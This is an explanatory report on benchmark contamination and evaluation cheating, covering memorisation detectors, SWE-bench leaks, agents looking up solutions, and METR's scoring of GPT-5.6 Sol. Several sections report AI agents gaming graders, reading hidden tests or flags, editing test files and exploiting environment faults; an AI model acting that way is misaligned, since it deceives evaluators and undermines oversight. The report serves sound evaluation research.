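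A detector separated twelve famous lines, with a median of 1,192 copies in the data, from unseen sentences with an AUC of 0.83 when the unseen sentences were the same lines with a word changed, and 0.94 when they were newly written modern sentences. The model and the famous lines didn't change, so the detector looked better only because the modern sentences were easier to tell apart from the famous lines. With twelve lines the estimates are rough, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

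When only one word was changed, the models preferred the original in at least 92% of pairs. For originals that had appeared between 1 and 999 times, the size of this preference did not clearly depend on the number of copies. An author's own word usually fits better than a substitute, so an evaluator who checked only which version the model prefers would mostly be measuring the author's choice of words rather than memorisation.

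Ordinary sentences from the middle of novels gave an AUC of only 0.60, and those with hundreds of copies were no easier to detect than those with fewer than ten. The signal became strong only above about 1,000 copies, where nearly every sentence is famous and a model may predict it easily for other reasons. Nik Khah tested models with up to 13 billion parameters on literary prose, and larger models may show clearer traces. For the models tested, a weak likelihood signal is little evidence of whether they were trained on a benchmark a few dozen times.

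### Contamination during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts at a problem and training rewards the successful ones. The model may therefore be rewarded for answering a test question correctly without learning to reproduce a given text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately included test problems in this kind of training and found that existing detectors, including Min-K%++, did little better than guessing (*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*).

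In one proposed method, evaluators ask the model for a solution, show it that solution and ask for a different one. They calculate the model's entropy at each token, which is high when probability is spread across many possible next tokens. If the entropy pattern is nearly the same in both solutions, the model may have settled on one route during training. This method raised AUC by up to 30% over earlier methods. But a model could also repeat its route because the problem has only one natural solution, so evaluators also need to compare the results with those on unseen problems.

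*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of contamination in the model's internal activity, which requires access to the model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that many detectors become unreliable for models trained to reason, so a negative result is weak evidence that such a model is uncontaminated.

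### Does the model prefer the published order?

If a benchmark file lists its items in an arbitrary order, a model that has never seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. Oren and colleagues published a test based on this idea in 2023. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) lists reordering among the statistical approaches to detecting contamination.

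The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole list in its published order, then repeats the calculation for many random orders. If the published order has a higher probability than all of 99 random ones, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. Every comparison uses the same items, so their difficulty, style and fame cannot explain the result.

The test requires the model's token probabilities and a published order that is arbitrary. If the items were sorted by topic or difficulty, a model could assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on it. The test also doesn't detect items that appeared in the training data one at a time or in paraphrase. A higher probability for the published order shows that the file was in the training data, but not that it raised the model's score.

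### Writing the test again

Evaluators can directly measure how much memorised items raise a score by writing a new test of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from language models.

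If the new problems were harder, scores would fall even without contamination. The researchers therefore matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models that could not have seen GSM8K, because they predate it, also did about equally well on both sets.

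Scores fell by up to about 8% on the new problems. Most versions of Phi and Mistral did worse, but the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it was not relying on memory alone.

The leading models may have learned arithmetic well enough that memorising GSM8K items gave them no advantage, or their developers may have filtered the training data better. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. They consider it unlikely that Mistral filtered the data for that model alone.

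Contamination did not fully explain the gaps. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models were trained on a few GSM8K problems and showed almost no gap, while one of the models with the largest gaps did not assign the text an especially high probability. Developers can also overfit a benchmark by training on similar problems or by keeping the model version that scores best on it.

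Rewriting existing items takes less work than inventing new ones, but the changes can make an item harder. *RePro* (2026) pairs each rewritten mathematics problem with a computer-checked proof, then tests whether drops in accuracy correlate with changes in length, wording, the size of the numbers or the complexity of the solution. If they do, contamination may not be the cause.

### SWE-bench Verified: solutions from memory

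The best-documented case of contamination in a major benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained information from the release notes of Django, the software being repaired, and a correct guess that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1. In this instance, the model's training data may have included the source material but not the benchmark item.

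OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview remembered each task in the benchmark.

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID and description, the original repair and the tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried different prompts to get the other model to reveal details of the task, changing its approach in response to the answers.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong".
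4. For strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples that the company published.

All three models recalled solutions. GPT-5.2-Chat reproduced a fix from a short piece of a report, including the exact condition the fix added to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function, recalled the four changed lines and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

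OpenAI published examples but no overall rate. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates from a similar procedure. Experts revealed each report piece by piece and checked whether a model added correct details they had not yet shown. The four models tested gave evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the repair or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the software might guess. A comparison by Liang and colleagues, cited in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), helps with this problem. Leading models reproduced SWE-bench repairs far more often than similar code from outside the benchmark.

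### How much did memory raise SWE-bench scores?

The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so they added at most 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. Exposure may also have helped on other tasks, whether or not the model could have solved them without it.

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect by disguising the software. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing its behaviour. A name such as "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

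Unfamiliar names might make any task harder, so the researchers also disguised tasks that were newer than the models. The models needed more steps on these, but their scores stayed about the same, which suggests that the disguise had removed an advantage on the old tasks. That advantage may have come from knowing the layout and vocabulary of popular software rather than from remembering repairs, and such knowledge would also help with real work on that software.

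*BenchChecker* (2026) removes tasks that it classes as contaminated and recalculates the scores of the top ten submissions. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by at most 11.8% of their original value, which would turn a score of 70% into about 62%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, the largest fall was 55.9%. If the removed tasks were also easier than the rest, these figures overstate the effect of memorisation.

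### Flawed tests push the other way

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or programmer.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the bug report never specified. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the bug report didn't mention. One bug report described a single fault, but the original repair had fixed three and the tests covered them all. A further 5.1% had other problems.

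The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. Like the exact warning message in the original SWE-bench, these flaws lower the scores of models that have not seen the original repair, so they do not offset the inflated scores of models that have.

### The recommended successor

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark, and no model had produced a complete repair word for word. Within eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

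OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and groups of five engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

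Some of these tasks had overly strict tests, or incomplete or misleading descriptions. Others had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, lax tests were the fault the engineers named most often; in the agent-assisted review, the figure was 4.1%. The best score, 80.3%, is higher than the share of tasks that either review found sound, so the model must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests could explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory could explain others.

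*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks and a harder set of 51. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the problems flagged by an automated audit. Repairing a faulty test makes a score easier to interpret but does not remove the original solution from a model's training data.

### Planting test items on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure more cleanly by training two models that differ only in whether their training data included the test. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, the models scored barely higher than with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum.

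These models had learned almost no mathematics and could reproduce a solution only when given the original problem. Their scores fell to practically zero when the researchers changed only the wording or only the numbers.

The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies. Sampling the models' output more randomly also weakened it, because one wrong token could stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution.

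Smaller amounts of contamination can have a delayed effect. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters five copies of GSM8K and MBPP test items early in a training run of 25 billion tokens. Scores rose at first, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the run. It returned when the researchers trained the models further on clean problems of the same kind, so a check made only before this stage would have missed it. After the further training, the exposed model scored more than 2 points higher than its uncontaminated counterpart in nearly every case, and the largest gap was about 4 points.

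The type of further training also mattered. Exposed models fine-tuned on worked solutions did better only on the tests they had seen, while those trained with reinforcement learning also did somewhat better on related tests, so part of what they gained from the leaked items applied to other tests.

Exposure late in training can have a larger effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 8.82 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. But when the questions appeared only in a short period of reinforcement learning, they made no significant difference. The exposed model averaged 39.7% and the clean one 40.5%.

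Contamination can also mislead research on how models learn. Some studies had reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when training rewarded their answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500, which Qwen could partly recite, but not on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards brought steady gains. They conclude that random rewards helped the model recall memorised answers. However, much of the apparent gain also came from the model adjusting to the prompt format, and the new problems were long calculations that differed from MATH-500 in type as well as age, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

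### When paraphrases help with new items

To measure how much paraphrased test items raise a score, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on both halves. MuSR contains reasoning problems told as stories. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the half used in training, then on the other half, with a range where they tried several kinds of duplicate.

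| Benchmark | Before training | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points even on problems it had not practised, so memory of individual items cannot explain that gain. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates had almost no effect or made the model worse. Those results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already seen about half of the test.

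The researchers call a gain "shallow" if it extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related tests. The MuSR gains seemed shallow, because scores on another set of detective stories did not rise. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those stories, which may have been too hard for it. Training on MBPP duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

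In a more realistic experiment, the team mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training examples, at a rate of 4 in 10,000 for each test item. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on test items they had not been trained on than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this gap was because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The team took the duplication rate from MBPP, whose exercises are common in code collections. It found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data it searched, so the experiment does not show that real MuSR scores are inflated by this much.

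A comparison like GSM1k would not detect gains of this kind. If practice on paraphrases helps equally with old and new items, the two scores will match, and the evaluator may conclude that the training data had no influence. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend adding a related test on which the model scores well above chance. A gain limited to MuSR is a real improvement if the aim is to solve that kind of story, but it is misleading if the score is meant to measure reasoning in general.

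Paraphrases also make it harder for benchmark makers to keep their items out of training data. Many makers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to find and exclude a file. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the file or a copy of it. OpenAI advises developers to filter strictly for these strings, and it advises benchmark makers to protect their files with passwords. But a canary string works only if it stays with the items, and people who discuss a problem online or write a variant usually leave it out.

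## What happens when an agent can look up the solution during the test?

Solution lookup means finding the answer during the test, on the internet or in the test environment, instead of working it out. An agent that can search the web may do this even if the test items were kept out of every model's training data. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, a hacking competition is held in March, and a contestant posts a solution in April. If an evaluator turns the competition into a test in May, the model can't have memorized the solution, but an agent running on that model may find the post.

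Fresh test items keep a model from recalling solutions it saw in training, but an agent with network access can still look up solutions posted online. Cutting the connection prevents this lookup, though not recall from training. Lookup also makes a score depend on when and how the evaluator ran the test. The same model might fail in March and pass in May only because someone posted the solution in between.

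### Finding the answer and satisfying the grader

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguishes two ways an agent can pass a test without the skill being tested. One is looking up the solution, which CAISI calls "solution contamination". The agent uses information that the evaluator did not mean to provide and that nobody would have in the situation the test imitates. For example, an agent fixing an old software fault may be able to read the repair a programmer later wrote, which nobody could have read when the fault was first reported.

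Grader gaming is possible because the automatic grader usually checks something simpler than what the evaluator wants to know. For instance, the evaluator may want a general fix, while the grader checks only whether the code passes a few tests. An agent can also combine grader gaming with looking up answers, for example by finding the hidden tests and then writing code that passes only those tests.

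Blocking web access does not stop an agent from finding answers that are already in the test environment. CAISI found that agents had obtained a Cybench flag from a configuration file that the evaluators had accidentally left accessible. A copy of an old software project can also include a record of later changes, including the fix the agent is supposed to write.

### What NIST found in old transcripts

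In late 2025 CAISI published a search of transcripts it had collected for other purposes. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains, several language models read each transcript together with the intended solution and a list of known loopholes. The models rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. The table combines these cases with the shares of all runs that Hamin and Edelman give, which are lower bounds.

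| Test | Unintended solution | Successful cases | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: three; o3: one | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Reading a later version of the software | o3: two | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passing the tests without a general repair | o4-mini: five | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version, 15 tasks | Causing the required effect without the intended vulnerability | Several models | 4.8% |

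In CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a known flaw in a program running on a server. The grader checks only whether a certain effect occurs, such as the server becoming unresponsive. Claude Opus 4, o1, o3, o4-mini and even the older GPT-4o produced the effect without exploiting that flaw. Several models did this on the same few tasks, which suggests that the weakness lay in those tasks rather than in one unusual model. On Cybench, by contrast, only o3 and GPT-5 looked up a flag. GPT-5 did so three times and o3 once, but CAISI ran the models different numbers of times, so this is not good evidence that GPT-5 does it more often.

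Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, some of them in most of their attempts, and none guessed correctly. Several models edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified, which gained them nothing because the scoring system restores the files before grading. The low success rates are therefore partly due to how well these tests were protected. A model that tried the same things on a less well-protected test could score much higher.

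Newer models behave similarly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to break the rules or go beyond the scope of its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The newest models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest releases are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

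### When searching the web is the task

Some tests are meant to measure how well an agent searches. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that an agent has to answer by finding information on the web, so evaluators cannot disconnect the agent from the web. The agent is expected to read pages about the subject of a question, but reading a page that gives away BrowseComp's own answer is a shortcut.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects a BrowseComp score after an improved detection system flagged 11 answers that an earlier version had missed. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions. The model still answered 8 correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

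If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have been about 85.9%. It did use that stricter rule for a set-up in which a single agent worked alone instead of directing others. The system flagged 3 answers there, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

The rerun is the better way to estimate ability, because it measures what the model can do without the leak. Marking the answers wrong would underestimate the model, which still got 8 of the 11 right in the rerun. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reports 11 flagged answers, but only 5 were still correct after the rerun. A rerun also corrects only the cases that someone has noticed, and the first detection system had missed the flagged answers for both models.

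An agent can come across an answer without needing it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. For 60 of them, the agent visited a page that contained both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so leaked answers could add very little to its score.

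A leaked answer matters more when the agent would otherwise have been wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues followed another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, step by step through the full MedQA test and found 39 steps at which it retrieved an answer. The agent's current answer was right in 8% of these cases before the retrieval and 90% at the next step. They counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet given an answer, so part of the jump comes from questions it was still working on. They also estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but they compared different questions, which may not have been equally hard.

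### Blocking the lookup and running the test again

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, measured the effect of lookup. ("Reward hacking" is a common name for exploiting loopholes to get a high score.) Cursor ran SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended for a time, once with open access and once with restricted access. For the restricted run, it removed each project's history and blocked the network except for sites from which agents install software packages.

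Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 14.1 percentage points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point.

Cursor also had an AI agent read 731 transcripts of Opus 4.8 working with open access, without telling it which attempts had passed. The agent judged that the model had retrieved the known repair in 63% of its successful attempts. The model's 87.1% score is about 637 successes, so it retrieved the repair in about 401 of them by that judgment. The 14.1-point fall under restricted access amounts to about 103 tasks. If the restrictions affected only tasks where the model had looked up the repair, it could still solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without it. This is close to Opus 4.6's 8 out of 11 on BrowseComp.

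Looking up solutions can also change which model appears better. The table gives some of Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test that covers several programming languages, with the models' effort settings in brackets.

| Model | Open access (%) | Restricted (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
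| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

With open access, Composer 2.5 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 and almost 3 points higher than Opus 4.6, but it scores lower than both with the restrictions. The restrictions lowered Opus 4.8's score by 4 to 5 points at its three lower effort settings and by 8 to 9 at the two highest, so higher effort may also give a model more opportunity to look up the repair.

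Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because the article recommends tests built from private code and names Cursor's own as an example. But the results also reflect poorly on Cursor's model, whose score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro.

The restrictions may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation that programmers normally consult. Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that the tasks could still be solved without this help, although newer models may use such material more. Jain adds that the size of the score drops depends on the prompt, and that models attempted reward hacking more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor's copies of the tests also predated a change by SWE-bench's maintainers that removed later fixes from the project histories. Evaluators with newer copies should find fewer leaks of that kind, which appeared in 9% of the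 transcripts, compared with 57% for fixes found on the web.

Nor are the restricted scores free of every shortcut, since models can still recall repairs from training.

### One model, three time horizons

When an agent uses an unintended solution, the evaluator must decide how to score the attempt. This decision changed the score on BrowseComp by less than a point, but in June 2026 it made an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to interpret.

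The evaluator was METR, an independent organisation that measures how difficult a task AI agents can complete. Its measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

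P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. With *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1, the agent would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, METR put leading models such as o3 at about 110 minutes.

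METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

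| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person a full day. It solves 30 as intended, passes another 30 by cheating, and fails the other 40.

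- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 ÷ 100 = 30%.
- If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, it is 30 ÷ 70 = 43%.
- If cheating counts as success, it is 60 ÷ 100 = 60%.

The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The agent fails most day-long tasks under the first two rules, so its horizon is probably shorter than a day. It passes most of them under the third, so its horizon is probably longer. In that case, if the test contains few tasks longer than a day, the evaluator has to extend the curve into a range with almost no data, where a small change in slope can add hundreds of hours to the horizon.

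The evaluator wants to know what share of the 100 tasks the agent could have solved without cheating. If it could have solved a fraction *q* of the 30 tasks on which it cheated, the right figure is (30 + 30*q*) ÷ 100, so each scoring rule is in effect a guess about *q*.

Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, sets *q* to 0. This understates ability whenever the model takes a shortcut on a task it could have solved, as Opus 4.6 apparently did on most of its flagged BrowseComp questions. But the estimate can still be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success. This approach suits an evaluator who wants to know how often a model completes a task within the rules.

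Counting cheating as success sets *q* to 1, which overstates the model's ability unless it could have solved all of those tasks without cheating. Real programming projects have no hidden answer file, so a model couldn't complete them by finding one.

Discarding the attempts assumes that the agent would have succeeded on them as often as on the rest, which in the invented case means *q* = 43%. That assumption would be reasonable if cheating happened at random. If the agent cheats mostly on tasks it finds too hard, the remaining attempts make it look more capable than it is. If it cheats wherever a task has a loophole, whether or not it needs to, the bias could go either way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. That is why the interval for this estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five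 years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Two are far above 16 hours, beyond which METR regards results from this set of tasks as unreliable. The 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit, but its interval extends well above it, and the estimate depends on how METR detects and treats cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would make it look far ahead of both.

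METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review the text before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

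METR released an updated measurement in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks reduce the need to extend the curve beyond the data, but an evaluator still has to decide how to score an unintended solution.

### Closing the loopholes, and what it costs

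The surest way to prevent online lookup is to run the test offline. CAISI announced in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it would do this for all its coding evaluations. It had allowed internet access mainly so that agents could install software packages, which evaluators can install in advance. Offline tests are less realistic, though, because programmers normally consult documentation and search for error messages. An offline score may therefore understate what a model can do in ordinary work.

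For cybersecurity tests, CAISI chose a compromise: agents can install packages and visit a list of permitted sites. CAISI had seen agents use the web legitimately in its transcripts, for example to read software manuals or to look up known factors of large numbers in cryptography tasks. The list allows such uses, but someone has to choose the sites, and any useful site they overlook stays blocked.

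A permitted site can also contain the answer. CAISI found that agents obtained newer, repaired versions of software through the ordinary package installation system, the kind of access that Cursor's restrictions left open. Jain therefore calls Cursor's filter a best-effort control. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with Valyu, a research agent that appears to search selected sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Valyu found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in PubMed.

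Evaluators can instead leave the web open and block only the sites known to contain answers. This suits tests of search, but the list is never complete. Anthropic used a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and also had a model check the transcripts. It later found three cases that the check had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Writing clear rules takes less work than building new infrastructure, and CAISI found that its own rules were poor. Its Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs. Its CVE-Bench instructions were too broad, because they banned looking for any additional details about the vulnerability. Human security researchers often download a program's source code to study it, and CAISI considered that reasonable for an agent too. The new instructions permit this but forbid looking up analyses of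 the vulnerability or ready-made attacks. They also warn that causing the required effect in some other way will count as a failure.

Rules don't prevent violations by themselves, so evaluators also have to enforce them. CAISI suggests removing the affected attempts when violations are rare, and having a language model mark those attempts as failures when violations are common. Both methods require detecting the violations, and choosing between them raises the same problem METR faced with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rules can also be too strict. If they forbid something people normally do in the same work, the test measures the model under a handicap.

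Repairing the tasks can fix leaks and weak graders that network restrictions don't address. Evaluators can delete leftover solution files and project histories, keep agents from changing anything the grader relies on, and add hidden checks with different values, so that code written only to pass the visible tests fails. A new version of CVE-Bench closes loopholes through which models had passed without using the intended vulnerability. Such repairs take expert time, and a stronger model may find a loophole that earlier models missed. Repairs also make new scores hard to compare with old ones, and they help only the evaluators who install the new version, as Cursor's outdated copies show.

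Even evaluators who use the same version of a benchmark may run it under different conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it offline. CAISI learned of the difference from other evaluators' published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which condition to use.

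## When does a shortcut matter for judging danger?

People can reasonably disagree about what it means when a model uses a shortcut to pass a test of a dangerous ability. An agent that copies a Cybench flag from a website has not hacked anything, but a criminal who copies a published exploit (code that attacks a specific flaw) can break into any system that still has the flaw.

The case for ignoring passes that relied on shortcuts is that they are false alarms. If a model passed a biology test by picking the longest options, restricting it protects nobody, deprives people of a useful tool, and makes them trust the test less. The case for counting these passes is that a protocol the model memorised word for word is as useful to an attacker as one it worked out.

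Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a way to reconcile the two views. They imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries only because he has memorised the answer for each vase he has seen. He has no general ability to detect forgeries, but an auctioneer who deals only in those vases could still employ him. Similarly, a model that passes a test by recalling memorised answers lacks the general ability, but has a "deployment-specific" one in any setting where it is given only questions it has seen. An evaluator judging danger therefore has to ask whether the shortcut would work in the attacker's setting.

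### Three threats

If the threat is that a model gives a novice a hazardous laboratory protocol, then recalling the protocol from training is itself the dangerous ability. An evaluator who excluded everything the model had memorised would remove what the test should measure. But a model that remembers only the answer key, for example that the answer to question 212 is C, can't help anyone in a laboratory. A model that picks the longest option, a strategy that works well on WMDP-Bio, can't help either, because a misuser asks an open question and supplies no options.

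Even real knowledge may add little danger if people can find the same protocol with a search engine. Gekker and colleagues distinguish between absolute risk, which comes directly from the model, and marginal risk, which is the increase over what people could already do with other technology and public information. A memorised protocol adds marginal risk only if the model makes it easier to find, understand or use.

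If the threat is an attack on systems with a known, unpatched flaw, reading about the flaw is part of the attack, and real attackers can use published exploits too. CAISI's rules for CVE-Bench ban ready-made attacks, which makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether an agent can develop an exploit. An evaluator who wants to know how much harm an attacker could do with the agent should allow ready-made attacks and compare the result with what the same attacker could do with only a search engine.

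One of GPT-4o's passes on CVE-Bench is harder to classify. The model was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would put a server into an infinite loop. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding. An attacker who wants to take a website offline cares only that it stops responding. But overwhelming one test server is weak evidence that the method would work on a large website, which can usually absorb or block much more traffic. It is also no evidence that the model can exploit a software flaw.

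If the threat is that a model discovers flaws nobody knows about, recall and lookup are both shortcuts. A model that remembers a vulnerability may still show skill in exploiting it, but this doesn't show that it can find new ones. Some passes show neither skill. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract a flag from a file. It wrote a command and the output it expected, including the correct flag, without interacting with the test environment. In another case, a model had to output the same text as a certain file. It deleted the file, output nothing and got a nearly perfect score. Deleting the file wouldn't help an attacker, so that score should not count as evidence for any of the three threats.

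The threat also determines how often a model must succeed, since an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. Harding and Sharadin normally require reliable success, but accept that a single success may be a concern for some harmful abilities. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a programmer who uses a model to attack the infrastructure where he works. In this example, they set the danger threshold at code that spreads through the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts.

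### Why a failure can be better evidence than a pass

A shortcut that can only raise a score matters when a model passes a test for a dangerous ability. The model might have failed without the shortcut, so the pass does not establish that it has the ability (a rule-in claim). If the model fails even with the shortcut available, it would also have failed without it, so the result still supports the claim that the model lacks the ability (a rule-out claim).

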